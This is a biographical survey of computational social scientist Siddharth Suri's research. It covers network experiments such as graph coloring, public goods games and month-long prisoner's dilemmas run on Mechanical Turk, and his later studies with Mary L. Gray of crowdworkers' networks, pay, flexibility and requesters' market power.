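# Siddharth Suri: from computer science at Penn to Microsoft Research

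## Penn and Cornell, 2004 to 2008: testing how networks shape behavior

Siddharth Suri trained as a computer scientist and became a computational social scientist, studying human behavior with large data sets, computer models and online experiments. He took his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2007 under Michael Kearns. He was then a postdoctoral associate with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg at Cornell University, according to his Microsoft profile, *Siddharth Suri*. In 2008 he joined the Human & Social Dynamics group at Yahoo! Research. Duncan Watts led the group, according to platform.coop's *Siddharth “Sid” Suri*. Suri was a founding member of Microsoft Research New York City in 2012 and later moved to Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington, where he is a senior principal researcher.

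In his early work, Suri studied how network topology, the pattern of who is connected to whom, affects what people do. From Yahoo! onward, he ran experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace where people or companies, called requesters, post small computer tasks and pay crowdworkers to do them. Crowdworkers were at first the participants in his experiments and later the 

topic of *Ghost Work* (2019), a book he wrote with Mary L. Gray.

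### Doctoral work at Penn

Suri's first publications had no human participants. His bibliography on csauthors.net, *Siddharth Suri*, starts with two papers from 2004. One of them, *On Graph Problems in a Semi-streaming Model*, is about algorithms for graphs, which are networks made up of points and the links between them. A data-stream algorithm reads the links of a huge graph one at a time and has too little memory to keep them all, so it works from a compressed record. Suri published two more papers on streaming, in 2005 and 2008, both about measuring distances in a graph.

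In the other 2004 paper, *Economic Properties of Social Networks*, Suri and four co-authors, including Kakade and Kearns, combined statistical models of how social networks form with the classical theory of exchange markets. They used formal analysis, simulation and United Nations data on international trade to study how a network's structure affects economic quantities such as the variation in prices.

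A small example shows why a network's structure should affect prices. Suppose eight people each own a unit of milk and want wheat, and eight others each own a unit of wheat and want milk. If anyone can trade with anyone, milk and wheat exchange one for one. Now suppose six of the milk owners can trade only with two of the wheat owners, and the other two milk owners can trade only with the remaining six. In the first group a unit of milk trades for a third of a unit of wheat, and in the second it trades for three units. Everyone started with the same amount, so this ninefold difference comes entirely from who can trade with whom.

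Suri's doctoral thesis stayed with this theme, though its exact title is uncertain. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Siddharth Suri* gives the title as *The Effects of Network Structure on Strategic Behavior*, while Academic Tree's *Siddharth Suri, Ph.D* has "topology" in place of "structure". The University of Pennsylvania's *251st Commencement* (2007) lists Suri among the doctoral candidates of May 14 but prints no thesis titles. The two versions mean nearly the same thing. "Strategic behavior" here means choices in which one person's best move depends on what others do.

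### The coloring experiment

Such ideas are hard to test on real networks. A researcher may find that news travels fast in a company with a few very well-connected employees, but cannot change who talks to whom at the company to check whether those employees are the reason. For *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, published in *Science* in 2006, Kearns, Suri and Montfort built the networks themselves and assigned students to positions in them.

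The students' task was graph coloring, which means giving every vertex a color so that no two linked vertices have the same one. The smallest number of colors that makes this possible is the graph's chromatic number. Assigning rooms to university events is a problem of this kind. The events are vertices, the rooms are colors, and a link joins any two events that overlap in time.

In *Behavioral Graph Coloring*, an early description of the same experiment, Kearns, Montfort and Suri explained why they chose graph coloring. Research since the 1960s on "six degrees of separation" had found that people can discover short chains of acquaintances using only local knowledge. Finding short paths is also easy for a computer, whereas coloring a graph with the minimum number of colors is notoriously hard. Yet people with no special background can learn the rule quickly, and each player can see whether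 their own vertex is in conflict, even though only the group can solve the whole problem.

The experiment ran on two consecutive evenings in a laboratory with 38 workstations, one for each vertex. The *Science* paper dates the sessions to January 2006. *Behavioral Graph Coloring* gives January 2005, which is almost certainly a slip, since the researchers used a September 2005 field test of the system to design these sessions. Fifty-five Penn undergraduates took part, so 21 must have come on both evenings. Each participant controlled the color of one vertex and could change it at any time, choosing from a menu with exactly the minimum number of colors. Partitions hid the other screens, and the rules forbade talking. A run ended when no conflicts remained or after five minutes.

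Payment differed between the evenings. On the first, each of the 38 players earned $5 for every network the group solved, and nothing if even one conflict remained. On the second, a player earned $5 for finishing a run without a conflict of their own, even if others in the network still had conflicts. The researchers saw no noteworthy difference between the two schemes, but practice could have affected the comparison, because more than half of the players on the second evening had already practiced for an evening.

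The researchers used six topologies. The simplest was a cycle, a ring in which everyone has two neighbors. Two more added 5 or 20 random chords, links that cut across the ring, to imitate the mixture of local and long-distance ties in "small world" social networks. The fourth, the leader cycle, added two players to a ring of 36. They were linked to each other, and one was linked to every even position and the other to every odd position. The last two came from preferential attachment, a model in which a network grows by one vertex at a time and newcomers tend to link to vertices that already have many links, which produces hubs. The best-connected player had 13 neighbors when each newcomer brought two links, and 22 when each brought three.

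What players could see also varied, though everyone in a given run had the same view:

- In the low-information view, players saw their own color and their neighbors' colors.
- The medium view added a number beside each neighbor, giving that neighbor's count of links.
- The high view showed the whole network and everyone's current color.

Six topologies, three views and two payment schemes made 36 combinations. Each evening ended with a repeat of its first problem to check for learning, which brought the total to 38 runs.

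The students solved 31 of the 38 runs in a median time of 44 seconds. Six of the seven failures were on preferential-attachment networks. The figures below are from Kearns and colleagues, who counted each unsolved run as 300 seconds. The last column is for a simple computer algorithm they ran on the same networks.

| Network | Colors needed | Average distance between players (links) | Runs solved | Students' average time (seconds) | Algorithm's average color changes |
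|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cycle | 2 | 9.76 | 5 of 6 | 144 | 378 |
| Cycle with 5 chords | 2 | 5.63 | 7 of 7 | 121 | 687 |
| Cycle with 20 chords | 2 | 3.34 | 6 of 6 | 66 | 8,265 |
| Leader cycle | 2 | 2.31 | 7 of 7 | 41 | 8,797 |
| Preferential attachment, two links | 3 | 2.63 | 2 of 6 | 220 | 1,744 |
| Preferential attachment, three links | 4 | 2.08 | 4 of 6 | 155 | 4,703 |

Among the four cycles, players reached solutions faster when the distances between them were shorter. A ring with two colors has only two solutions, both strictly alternating. If two stretches of the ring have each settled into a different one, they conflict where they meet, and the conflict can only move along the ring one player at a time. Chords shorten the distance it has to move, even though they make the problem harder for the players they connect, who each have one more neighbor to differ from and no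 additional color to use.

Within the cycle family, the order of difficulty for the algorithm was the exact reverse of the order for the students. The algorithm picks a random vertex that is in conflict and gives it a color that none of its neighbors has, or any color at random if there is no such color. It needed 378 color changes on average on the simple cycle and 8,265 on the cycle with 20 chords, about 22 times as many. The students took 144 seconds on the first network and 66 on the second. The two orders can be compared despite the different units because the students' own color changes rose and fell almost exactly with their times.

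The difficulty of a network therefore depends on who or what is solving the problem, and by what method. With two colors, the algorithm finds a free color only when all of a vertex's neighbors match, which becomes rarer as the number of neighbors grows. When no color is free, the algorithm chooses at random.

The algorithm never changes the color of a vertex that is free of conflict, but many students said they had deliberately created a conflict where they had none, to break a stalemate. The researchers counted 181 such moves, leaving out any within two seconds of a player's last conflict to allow for reaction time. Some students also switched back and forth between two colors to tell their neighbors that both were available, although it is unclear whether the neighbors understood.

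More information led to faster solutions on the cycles. Players who could see the whole ring could tell which of the two possible colorings the group was closer to and quickly converged on it, while groups with only a local view often switched back and forth between the two. On the preferential-attachment networks, however, more information led to slower solutions, and all four runs with the full view failed. Kearns and colleagues suggested that the complex, fast-changing picture may have overwhelmed people, or that watching distant parts of the network may have distracted them from their own part, but they tested neither explanation.

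The finding that hub-heavy networks are harder for people holds on average across the three views, but apparently not for people who see only their neighbors. In the published results, each preferential-attachment network had two runs under each view, and the students solved all four low-information runs. The two-link network's other four runs failed, but its two solved runs averaged about 59 seconds, compared with 144 for the simple cycle.

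Distraction by distant activity can't fully explain the failures. Both medium-view runs on the two-link network also failed, and the medium view showed nothing distant, only a count of connections beside each neighbor. In the exit surveys, 39 responses mentioned trying to avoid conflicts with well-connected neighbors, which only players who could see those counts could do. Perhaps a group that defers to its hubs gets stuck with the colors the hubs pick first, but two failed runs are too few to tell.

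The researchers acknowledged the study's limits. The networks were small, which was largely unavoidable when everyone played at once in one room. Six topologies are a small sample of those possible, and the researchers imposed all six, whereas people outside a laboratory often choose their own connections. One could add that the preferential-attachment networks needed three or four colors and the cycles only two, so the families differed in number of colors as well as structure.

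Kearns and colleagues found it “tempting to contemplate” much larger studies on the web, and they listed the obstacles: paying participants, keeping them from dropping out, and controlling communication between them. Suri worked on these same problems a few years later, using paid participants on Mechanical Turk.

### Cornell

At Cornell, Suri took a theoretical approach to how people choose their own connections. *Strategic network formation with structural holes* (2008), which he wrote with Kleinberg, Éva Tardos and a further coauthor, is about the networks that form when people choose links for their own advantage. In the coloring experiment, by contrast, the network was fixed and the unknown was how people would behave. A structural hole is a gap between people or groups who have no direct contact, and whoever bridges it can profit as the go-between. One such person in an organization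 may do very well, and the paper is about what happens when everyone tries to take that role.

Suri worked with Kleinberg and other Cornell researchers again on *Inferring social ties from geographic coincidences*, which appeared in 2010, by which time he was at Yahoo!. The paper used public data from a photo-sharing site to estimate how likely two users were to have a social tie if they had been in roughly the same place at roughly the same time on several occasions. Even a very small number of coincidences could make a tie likely. People who keep their list of friends private may therefore reveal part of it through the times and places of their photographs.

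## Yahoo! Research and Microsoft Research New York, 2008 to 2017: experiments on Mechanical Turk

When Suri joined Yahoo! Research in 2008, he wanted to study how the structure of a network affects people's ability to cooperate. Researchers usually ran such experiments with undergraduates in a university computer lab, as Suri had for the coloring experiment. Yahoo! had no undergraduates, he told GeekWire when *Ghost Work* came out, so he and his colleagues worked out how to hire participants on Mechanical Turk. Web-based behavioral experiments with paid participants are known as virtual labs. Suri and his colleagues first repeated experiments from ordinary laboratories, then tried ones that would be hard to run there, such as a game that the same people played every working day for a month.

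Duncan Watts, a sociologist and former professor at Columbia University, led Suri's group at Yahoo! and worked on all three of the main experiments from these years. The random chords in the coloring experiment imitated the "small-world" model of networks, which Watts and Steven Strogatz published in 1998.

### The public goods experiment

Many people are conditional cooperators, meaning that they contribute to a common cause if others do. Cooperation should therefore last longer in a network where a person's neighbors are also neighbors of each other, because they can encourage one another. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, tested this idea with a game of ten rounds. In each round every player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared project. The player kept the rest, and also earned 0.4 points for every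 point that they or their neighbors had contributed:

points earned = (10 − own contribution) + 0.4 × (own contribution + neighbors' contributions)

Suppose a player has five neighbors. If all six people contribute everything, the player earns 0.4 × 60 = 24 points. If nobody contributes, the player earns 10. A player who keeps everything while the five neighbors give everything earns 30, and one who gives everything while they give nothing earns 4. Each point contributed lowers the giver's earnings by 0.6 points and raises the neighbors' combined earnings by 2. A player therefore earns most by giving nothing, whatever the others do, but everyone earns more if everyone gives than if nobody does.

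Suri and Watts put 24 players at a time into one of five networks. Everyone had five neighbors, so the game looked the same from every position. The networks differed in how many of a player's neighbors were linked to each other. In a network made up of four separate groups of six, all of them were. A random network had only 9% of the possible links between neighbors, and the other three networks had 80%, 60% and 41%.

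Before using these networks, the researchers checked whether people on Mechanical Turk played like people in a laboratory. They ran 24 games in groups of four, copying an earlier laboratory study, and the contributions closely matched those in that study. In another 16 games, they alternated between paying a cent and half a cent per point, which made little difference. The other 73 of their 113 games used the networks of 24 players.

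The first 23 network games had only human players. Contributions declined similarly over the ten rounds in all five networks, with no significant difference in any round. But each network had only three to eight games, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, 2018), a later experiment with 2,675 participants, found that clustering predicted cooperation when people could not change their partners. Suri and Watts's result is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect of topology than against any effect.

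In 30 further games, Suri and Watts had a computer play four of the 24 positions, each of which always contributed 10 points or always contributed nothing. They did not tell the players, and acknowledged that experimental economists reject such deception on principle. Almost every human player had exactly one of these artificial neighbors. People contributed more when that neighbor gave 10 points and less when it gave nothing, so they were indeed conditional cooperators. But the effect was no larger in the more clustered networks. Links between neighbors made their contributions more alike, which could mean that they all gave more or all gave less.

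The last 20 games tested whether generosity spreads. This time the four artificial players always gave everything and sat in two adjacent pairs, so some people had a generous neighbor and others were two steps away from one. Those two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in the all-human games, so the artificial players' generosity increased giving only among their direct neighbors. People next to two generous players gave less than people next to one, though more than people next to none. Suri and Watts thought that having too many generous neighbors tempted people to take advantage of them.

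This contradicted a recent claim by James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis that cooperation spreads up to three steps through a network. They had reanalyzed games in which players joined a new group every round, so their "steps" partly measured how long an influence lasted. Suri and Watts used fixed networks, which come closer to what the claim ordinarily means. They also explained why contagion might fail in the public goods game, where a neighbor's generosity gives nobody a financial reason to respond because keeping a point always earns 0.6 points more than giving it. In a coordination game, by contrast, someone whose neighbor switches has a clear reason to switch too, which then gives the next person a reason. The coloring game had a similar chain of pressures.

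Anyone who wants to increase cooperation by subsidizing a few generous people should spread them out. In four of the five networks, the other players' extra contributions at least matched what the four generous players had added.

### The guide to virtual labs

Winter Mason and Suri published a guide for other behavioral researchers in 2012, based on this experience. Getting 24 people to play at once was the hard part, because Amazon had designed Mechanical Turk for tasks that people do alone. They solved this by building a panel first. A researcher runs small games, which fill up quickly, and asks the players whether they want to hear about later ones. In the public goods study, 85% said yes. The researcher then messages the panel the evening before a large game. A game for 24 needs a panel of about 72, since about a third will probably turn up.

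Players arrive at different times and read instructions at different speeds, so Mason and Suri recommended an online waiting room that shows how many players have arrived and how many more the game needs. Once the game starts, the software must choose for anyone who stops responding so that the others can continue. Suri and Watts discarded any game in which the software had made more than 10% of the choices. This removed 21 of 94 large games, leaving the 73 they reported.

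The guide cited research that workers would accept as little as $1.38 an hour and earned about $4.80 an hour on average. Higher pay got more work done, and faster, but did not improve its quality in the tasks researchers had tested. Mason and Suri suggested starting with low pay and raising it if too few people took the task. They defended low wages partly by arguing that most workers did not depend on the money and could always decline. Yet the guide also cited a survey in which 12% of American workers and 27% of Indian workers said Mechanical Turk was their main source of income.

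To catch careless answers, Mason and Suri recommended including questions whose answers a researcher can check. In one study of Wikipedia articles, such questions had reduced invalid responses from 48.6% to 2.5%. They also suggested looking for suspiciously fast work and for patterns such as choosing the first option every time.

Some participants cheated the experimenter directly. For one game, Suri paid workers 50 cents for passing a quiz beforehand and posted each place in the game as a separate task. Two workers accepted as many places as they could, waited until the game had started without them, and then submitted all their quizzes, which cost Suri about $200. The remedy was to post the game as a single task that each worker could accept only once.

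### Letting players choose their partners

Suri and Watts had ended their public goods paper by asking what would happen if players could change their network. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) tested this in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, using a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner chooses, but two cooperators do better than two defectors.

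Groups of 24 played 12 rounds. Each player started with five partners and made one choice per round, which applied to all their partners. Players could see everyone's choices from the previous five rounds. Depending on the game, they could change up to one, three or five partnerships after every round, every three rounds or every six. Either partner could end a link alone, but a new link needed the consent of both. Over four weeks, 108 people played in 94 games, an average of about 21 games each. The researchers' statistical model accounted for experience and for differences between individuals.

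With fixed partners, cooperation declined during the game. When players could change partners after every round or every three rounds, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game and collapsed near the end. Even one change every three rounds, or three changes in a whole game, significantly increased cooperation. More frequent changes increased it further, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

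Cooperators rarely punished defectors by dropping them, because a player with one change to make could gain 4 points a round by adding a cooperator but save only 1 by dropping a defector. Only 10% of changes were deletions, and cooperators accepted about 40% of the defectors' offers to link. Wang and colleagues ran 12 of the games with modified payoffs that made dropping a defector worth more than adding a cooperator.

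| Choices | Original points per partner | Modified points per partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | −1 | −5 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 7 | 7 |
| Both defect | 1 | −1 |

Cooperating with a defector now lost a player 5 points, five times as many as before, so dropping a defector saved more points than a new cooperating partner would bring. Cooperation rose and lasted longer, although the larger loss could have discouraged it. In seven of nine games, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Deletions rose to 22% of changes. The freedom to leave therefore protects cooperation best when a defector takes away more points than a new cooperating partner would add.

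Because players could see one another's records, the experiment could not separate the effect of changing partners from the effect of reputation. When Melamed and colleagues varied the two independently, they found that reputation influenced whom people chose, but only the ability to change partners affected how much they cooperated. They also found realistic conditions in which fixed networks produced as much cooperation as changing ones.

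### The move to Microsoft in 2012

Yahoo! Labs approved the partner experiment, but Suri and Watts worked for Microsoft by the time it was published. Yahoo! had announced in April 2012 that it would cut 2,000 jobs, about 14% of its workforce, and the cuts affected research staff, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft Taps Yahoo Scientists for New York Research Lab*. Jennifer Chayes, who ran Microsoft's New England laboratory, heard of trouble at Yahoo! and wrote to the economics and computing researcher David Pennock to ask if he was all right. Chayes told Xconomy, in *Microsoft Adds NYC Research Site Targeting Social Science Questions*, that Pennock had long been on a list of people Microsoft hoped to hire.

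Microsoft Research New York City opened on May 3, 2012, under Chayes. In a review of its first year, Chayes named 15 founding researchers and placed Suri in computational and behavioral social science, with Watts, Dan Goldstein, Sharad Goel and Jake Hofman. Fourteen of the new lab's researchers came from Yahoo!, according to Daily Research News Online's *Microsoft Hires Yahoo! Researchers for New NYC Lab* (2012).

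Knies's announcement, *Microsoft Research Debuts N.Y.C. Lab*, first applies the label "founding members" only to Pennock, Watts and the machine-learning researcher John Langford. But further down, it includes Suri and four others in "the group of founding members". That year, Suri, Goldstein and Preston McAfee won the best paper award at a leading conference on economics and computing.

### A month of prisoner's dilemmas

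A laboratory session usually lasts an hour or two, which may be too short to learn whether cooperation survives. If two people play a prisoner's dilemma for exactly ten rounds, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last one. If both expect that, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to round one. Earlier experiments had found that players began to defect sooner as they gained experience, but the change was slow, and the sessions ended before anyone could see how early defection would eventually begin.

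In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin, Suri and Watts (2017) had people play the Prisoner's Dilemma on 20 consecutive weekdays in August 2015. Each day participants played 20 games of ten rounds, each with a new random, anonymous partner. In each round, both players earned 5 points if they both cooperated and 3 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 1. Players earned about $7.66 an hour, plus a $20 bonus for completing at least 18 days. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished, and together they made 374,251 decisions.

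For about the first week, players defected earlier and earlier, as the theory predicts. From day 7 onward, the researchers detected no significant day-to-day change in when people first defected. Overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout the month.

The reason appears to be a large minority whom Mao and colleagues called resilient cooperators. In at least 80% of their games during the stable period, these 36 players, almost 40% of those who finished, kept cooperating for as long as their partner did. Playing this way earned them less than the others on every day after the first. In a survey at the end, 38 people said they had played this way, including 33 of the 36. Others had cooperated at first but gave up after partners repeatedly exploited them, so a one-day experiment would have counted too many people as committed cooperators.

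The researchers then simulated players who learn from experience and choose whatever they expect to pay best. When all the players were like this, they defected earlier and earlier until they were defecting from the first round. When 40% were resilient cooperators, the first defection stayed near the end of the game for 4,000 games, ten times the length of the experiment. The tipping point was about 10% resilient cooperators. The claim that cooperation can last indefinitely rests on this model, since the experiment included less than three weeks of stable play. The model also failed to reproduce the overnight recovery in cooperation between sessions.

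The design may also partly explain the high level of cooperation, which began above 80%, compared with 40% to 60% in most earlier studies. The participants played in two separate groups of 56 and 57, so over 400 games each person would meet every other member of their group about seven times. They could not recognize one another, but Mao and colleagues acknowledged that participants might have guessed they would meet again.

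### Objections to Mechanical Turk as a laboratory

The participants in these experiments were not a representative sample of any country. The panel for the public goods experiment was 62% male and 70% white, and about two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. The participants in the month-long study were between 18 and 61 years old and came from 31 US states. Mason and Suri acknowledged the problem, but the usual alternative was undergraduates at a single university. Such samples may be good enough for studying how incentives affect cooperation, but the 40% is not a reliable estimate of the share of resilient cooperators in the population. Audiences kept asking Suri who the workers were, and he began to study that question with Mary L. Gray in 2012.

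Some participants also had a great deal of practice. Almaatouq, Becker and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Empirica* that Amazon's terms prevented researchers from finding out whether someone had already taken part in similar experiments, which raised concerns about "professional" participants. Within their own panel, Suri and Watts found that people who had played as many as 40 games contributed about as much as newcomers, but this does not rule out an effect of taking part in other researchers' experiments.

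Critics also doubted that people working at home for small sums would pay attention. In three studies, Hauser and Schwarz (*Attentive Turkers*, 2016) found that people on Mechanical Turk did better on attention checks than college participants. They had expected this because workers learn from experience, but workers may also learn to spot the checks without reading everything else carefully. Suri's games had a better safeguard, because players had to pass a quiz on the rules and their pay depended on their choices.

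AI has since made the problem of attention much worse, at least for surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded what they typed and pasted. Over 80% of participants on Mechanical Turk showed signs of AI-assisted answers, compared with under 10% on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. All participants had approval rates above 98% from earlier work, so filtering by reputation, as researchers had long done, did not help. Ordinary attention checks don't help much either, because AI models pass them easily.

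Xu and Malkin could not confirm that any particular answer came from AI, and they counted help with grammar as AI use. Even so, the gap between the platforms is too large to dismiss. AI use was also hard to prevent. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data. On Prolific, they found no AI use among people they had asked to avoid it, but there had been little to begin with.

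Suri's experiments ended years before such chatbots existed, so none of this undermines them. The findings also may not apply to games in which people have 30 seconds to choose a number, since Xu and Malkin studied written answers. But anyone who wants to repeat the experiments will need another source of participants. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026 and closed the site on September 30 without giving a specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). Mao and colleagues published the code and data from the month-long study, so other researchers could adapt the code to a different platform.

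## Work with Mary L. Gray, 2012 to 2020: the study of crowdworkers and Ghost Work

Suri told GeekWire that when audiences asked about the workers on Mechanical Turk, he could answer only with demographic statistics. Mary L. Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft Research, also wanted to know who the workers were, and shortly after Suri joined Microsoft, she proposed that the two of them study the workers together.

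Gray and a field team interviewed workers at length, watched them work, and found things that nobody had thought to measure. Suri and other colleagues then used surveys and experiments to find out how common they were. Suri had worked on crowdsourcing for over five years without realizing that crowdworkers talked to each other.

They studied workers in the United States and India on four platforms. Mechanical Turk and UHRS, Microsoft's in-house platform, offered small tasks and left workers largely to themselves. The other two organized people into teams. The figures below come from *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), by Gray, Ali and colleagues, including Suri. Some people used more than one platform.

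| Platform | Typical work | Survey respondents | Interviews in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Small tasks for any requester | 451 | 62 |
| UHRS | Small tasks for Microsoft | 684 | 33 |
| LeadGenius | Finding business contacts for companies | 188 | 21 |
| Amara | Captioning and translating videos | 168 | 2 |

A survey posted on Mechanical Turk mostly attracts people who like doing surveys. To reach others, the researchers also put the invitation inside ordinary tasks, so that someone who had sorted ten emails would see a link offering extra pay for the survey. They couldn't do this on UHRS, where outside vendors managed the workers. The project ultimately included over 200 interviews, according to Matt Bodie's review of *Ghost Work* for Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship.

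With the surveys, Suri could give his audiences a better answer. Almost 70% of the Mechanical Turk workers had at least a bachelor's degree, and about 77% were between 18 and 37, according to Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work Reader's Guide*. Only 4% earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. Depending on the platform, 46% to 71% of workers gave money as their main reason for working. Others mainly wanted experience, a use for their free time or the chance to be their own boss. In *More Than Money* (2019), Chen, Suri and Gray used survey responses from 1,700 people on four platforms to study how such motives varied with demographics and participation.

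### Why crowdworkers cooperate

Requesters hire crowdworkers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The API doesn't show whether workers know each other, so requesters usually assumed they didn't. Gray and colleagues found that workers in India helped one another deal with administration, find good tasks and get the advice and company that an office would have provided.

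Administrative problems could keep people off the platform. Amazon rejected an application from Joseph, a 22-year-old student in Kerala, because his identity papers showed an old address. (All the names are pseudonyms.) He bought an account from an agency but soon lost it to a suspension. On Facebook he then found a man who no longer used his own account. Joseph worked through that account, and the man deposited Amazon's paper checks, kept 20% and sent Joseph the rest, about $330 a month.

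Others shared news of good tasks. Fareed supported his family through Mechanical Turk, and when well-paid work appeared, his friends phoned him and hung up before the call connected, so that it was free. Some people shared the work itself. Poonam and her husband Sanjay passed UHRS tasks back and forth, since she was better with language and he knew design. When the researchers asked Kali, a former electrical engineer who worked on UHRS at home, how to improve the platforms, she told them to "open an office so that I can meet my co-workers!"

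To measure how workers shared tasks, the team paid people on Mechanical Turk 25 cents to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. Of 4,856 responses, 41.3% came through online forums and 36.0% through Mechanical Turk's own search. Forums accounted for 55.4% of the responses on days when more than 100 people took part, but only 21.8% on quieter days. Workers seem to have helped each other less often with the tasks themselves. In the survey, only about 10% of workers said they typically asked a forum, friend or relative when they didn't understand instructions.

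The interviews can't show how many crowdworkers have such connections, because the team found some interviewees through forums and other workers' referrals, which favors people who know other workers.

### Mapping the network

*The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (2016), by Yin, Gray and colleagues including Suri, describes an attempt to map all the connections among workers on Mechanical Turk. In August and September 2015, each participant chose a nickname, exchanged nicknames with workers they knew, and entered those nicknames to create links. Everyone received $1 however many links they added, so nobody had a financial reason to invent any. The researchers considered the 10,354 participants to be close to a census of active workers.

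Only 1,389 of them, or 13.4%, had a link to anyone. Half of these had no more than two links, but one person had 321. The largest connected group had 994 members, mostly Americans who communicated through forums. Connected workers in other countries were mostly in much smaller groups and relied more on one-to-one contact such as messages, which fits what Gray's team had seen in India.

The 13.4% figure is probably an underestimate, because more than half of the unconnected workers also used forums, where they could learn from people without ever asking for their nicknames.

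| | Connected workers | Unconnected workers |
|---|---|---|
| Active for more than a year | 54.9% | 45.9% |
| Used forums | 83.0% | 55.5% |
| Had Amazon's "Masters" qualification | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| Average share of work approved | 98.6% | 97.4% |

The small difference in approval rates matters because many requesters accept only workers with very high rates, so one percentage point can open up many more tasks. Connected workers also tended to find the mapping task earlier. Yin and colleagues could not tell whether connections helped workers succeed or whether workers who were already successful were more likely to join forums and stay on the platform.

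The map was also relevant to the structural-holes paper from Suri's time at Cornell, in which he and his co-authors predicted that many people would bridge gaps in a network, which would reduce the benefits of doing so. On Mechanical Turk, about a third of connected workers regularly used more than one forum, so news could travel between communities by many routes.

The map raised a concern about Suri's earlier experiments, because participants who discuss an experiment may no longer give independent answers. Random assignment still produces comparable groups when participants know each other.

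### What workers would pay for flexible timing

The crowdworkers Gray interviewed felt that they had to be constantly on call because others quickly took the best tasks, though many people assume that crowdworkers can work whenever they like. Suri called this hypervigilance and told GeekWire that it surprised him more than any other downside of the work. Requesters disliked it too, because so many workers responded to each new task that it was hard to choose the most qualified.

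In *Running Out of Time*, Yin, Suri and Gray (2018) set out to measure the monetary value of flexibility. They could not control when other requesters posted tasks, so they tested a narrower kind of flexibility by varying how long workers had to finish a task after accepting it. A phone call or a crying child can make workers miss this limit, and those who miss it don't get paid.

Their first experiment offered each worker up to 100 product reviews to classify as positive or negative, for 5 cents each. Classifying a review took less than 30 seconds on average. Of the 1,999 people who signed up, 1,379 accepted at least one task. The experiment randomly assigned each worker a time limit of a minute, an hour or a day per review. Workers with a one-day limit kept each review open for 66 seconds on average, compared with 23 seconds for those with a one-minute limit, and took fewer breaks between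 reviews. They also accepted slightly more tasks and were no less accurate. A small minority of workers accounted for most of the change in timing.

The second experiment varied pay as well. Of 1,800 people who signed up, 1,079 completed at least one task.

| Pay per task | Average tasks completed, one-minute limit | Average tasks completed, one-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 59.4 | 65.9 |
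| 4 cents | 64.5 | 75.0 |
| 5 cents | 72.5 | 76.6 |

Workers who earned 4 cents per task with a one-day limit did slightly more tasks than workers who earned 5 cents with a one-minute limit. The researchers fitted a statistical model to these results to calculate the value of the extra time. In the model, the longer limit added 7.02 tasks at 4 cents, and each additional cent of pay added 5.76. The extra time was therefore worth 7.02 ÷ 5.76 = 1.22 cents per task, about 30% of the 4-cent pay.

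The hourly value of flexibility depends on how long a task takes. Workers with a one-minute limit spent 18.9 seconds on each 4-cent task, which makes the flexibility worth $2.32 an hour. Those with a one-day limit kept the task open for 51.2 seconds, which makes it worth $0.86 an hour. They probably spent some of that time on other things, so Yin and colleagues treated $0.86 as a minimum.

These averages combine very different results for casual and committed workers. Among people who spent ten hours a week or less on Mechanical Turk, the longer limit had no detectable effect on how much work they did. Among those who spent more than 30 hours, who depended most on the platform, it increased the number of completed tasks by about 24%. The experiment did not measure what workers would pay to stop watching for new tasks, which was the problem they had described to Gray.

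### Requesters' market power

Suri and Gray had also begun to ask why pay was so low. With Sara Kingsley, then a doctoral intern at Microsoft, they wrote a 2014 draft, *Monopsony and the Crowd*, about whether requesters had monopsony power, meaning that employers rather than competition set wages. In *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, Kingsley, Gray and Suri (2015) examined all the tasks they could collect from the site on one day in August 2014. Ten percent of requesters had posted 98% to 99% of the tasks.

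The platform's rules gave requesters further advantages. Requesters set the price in advance, and workers could not negotiate. Requesters could see a worker's approval rate, but Amazon did not show workers how often a requester rejected work. A requester could refuse to pay for work and still keep it. Outside researchers had built Turkopticon, a browser extension that let workers rate requesters, but it could not recover lost wages.

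Kingsley and colleagues used these features to explain why higher pay did not improve the quality of work, a finding that Mason and Suri had reported in their guide for researchers. Kingsley and colleagues argued that the market matched people badly with tasks, because workers knew little about requesters and requesters could not pay better workers more for the same task. Some people had instead concluded that Mechanical Turk attracted bad workers. Kingsley and colleagues had no similar platform without these features for comparison, and they acknowledged that they could not show that requesters paid less than the work was worth.

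Economists have a more direct measure of an employer's power, the elasticity of labor supply:

elasticity = percentage change in the labor an employer gets ÷ percentage change in the pay it offers

*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020), which Suri co-authored, estimated that the elasticity of labor supply to a requester on Mechanical Turk was about 0.1. A requester who cut pay by 10% would therefore lose only about 1% of its labor supply. In a perfectly competitive market, the elasticity would be infinite, because an employer who cut pay by a cent would lose all its workers.

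They reached this figure in two ways. They used machine learning on a large collection of posted tasks to separate differences in pay from other differences that might attract or deter workers. They also reanalyzed five experiments that had set pay at random. The two methods gave similar results, so hidden differences between well-paid and badly paid tasks are less likely to explain the low figure.

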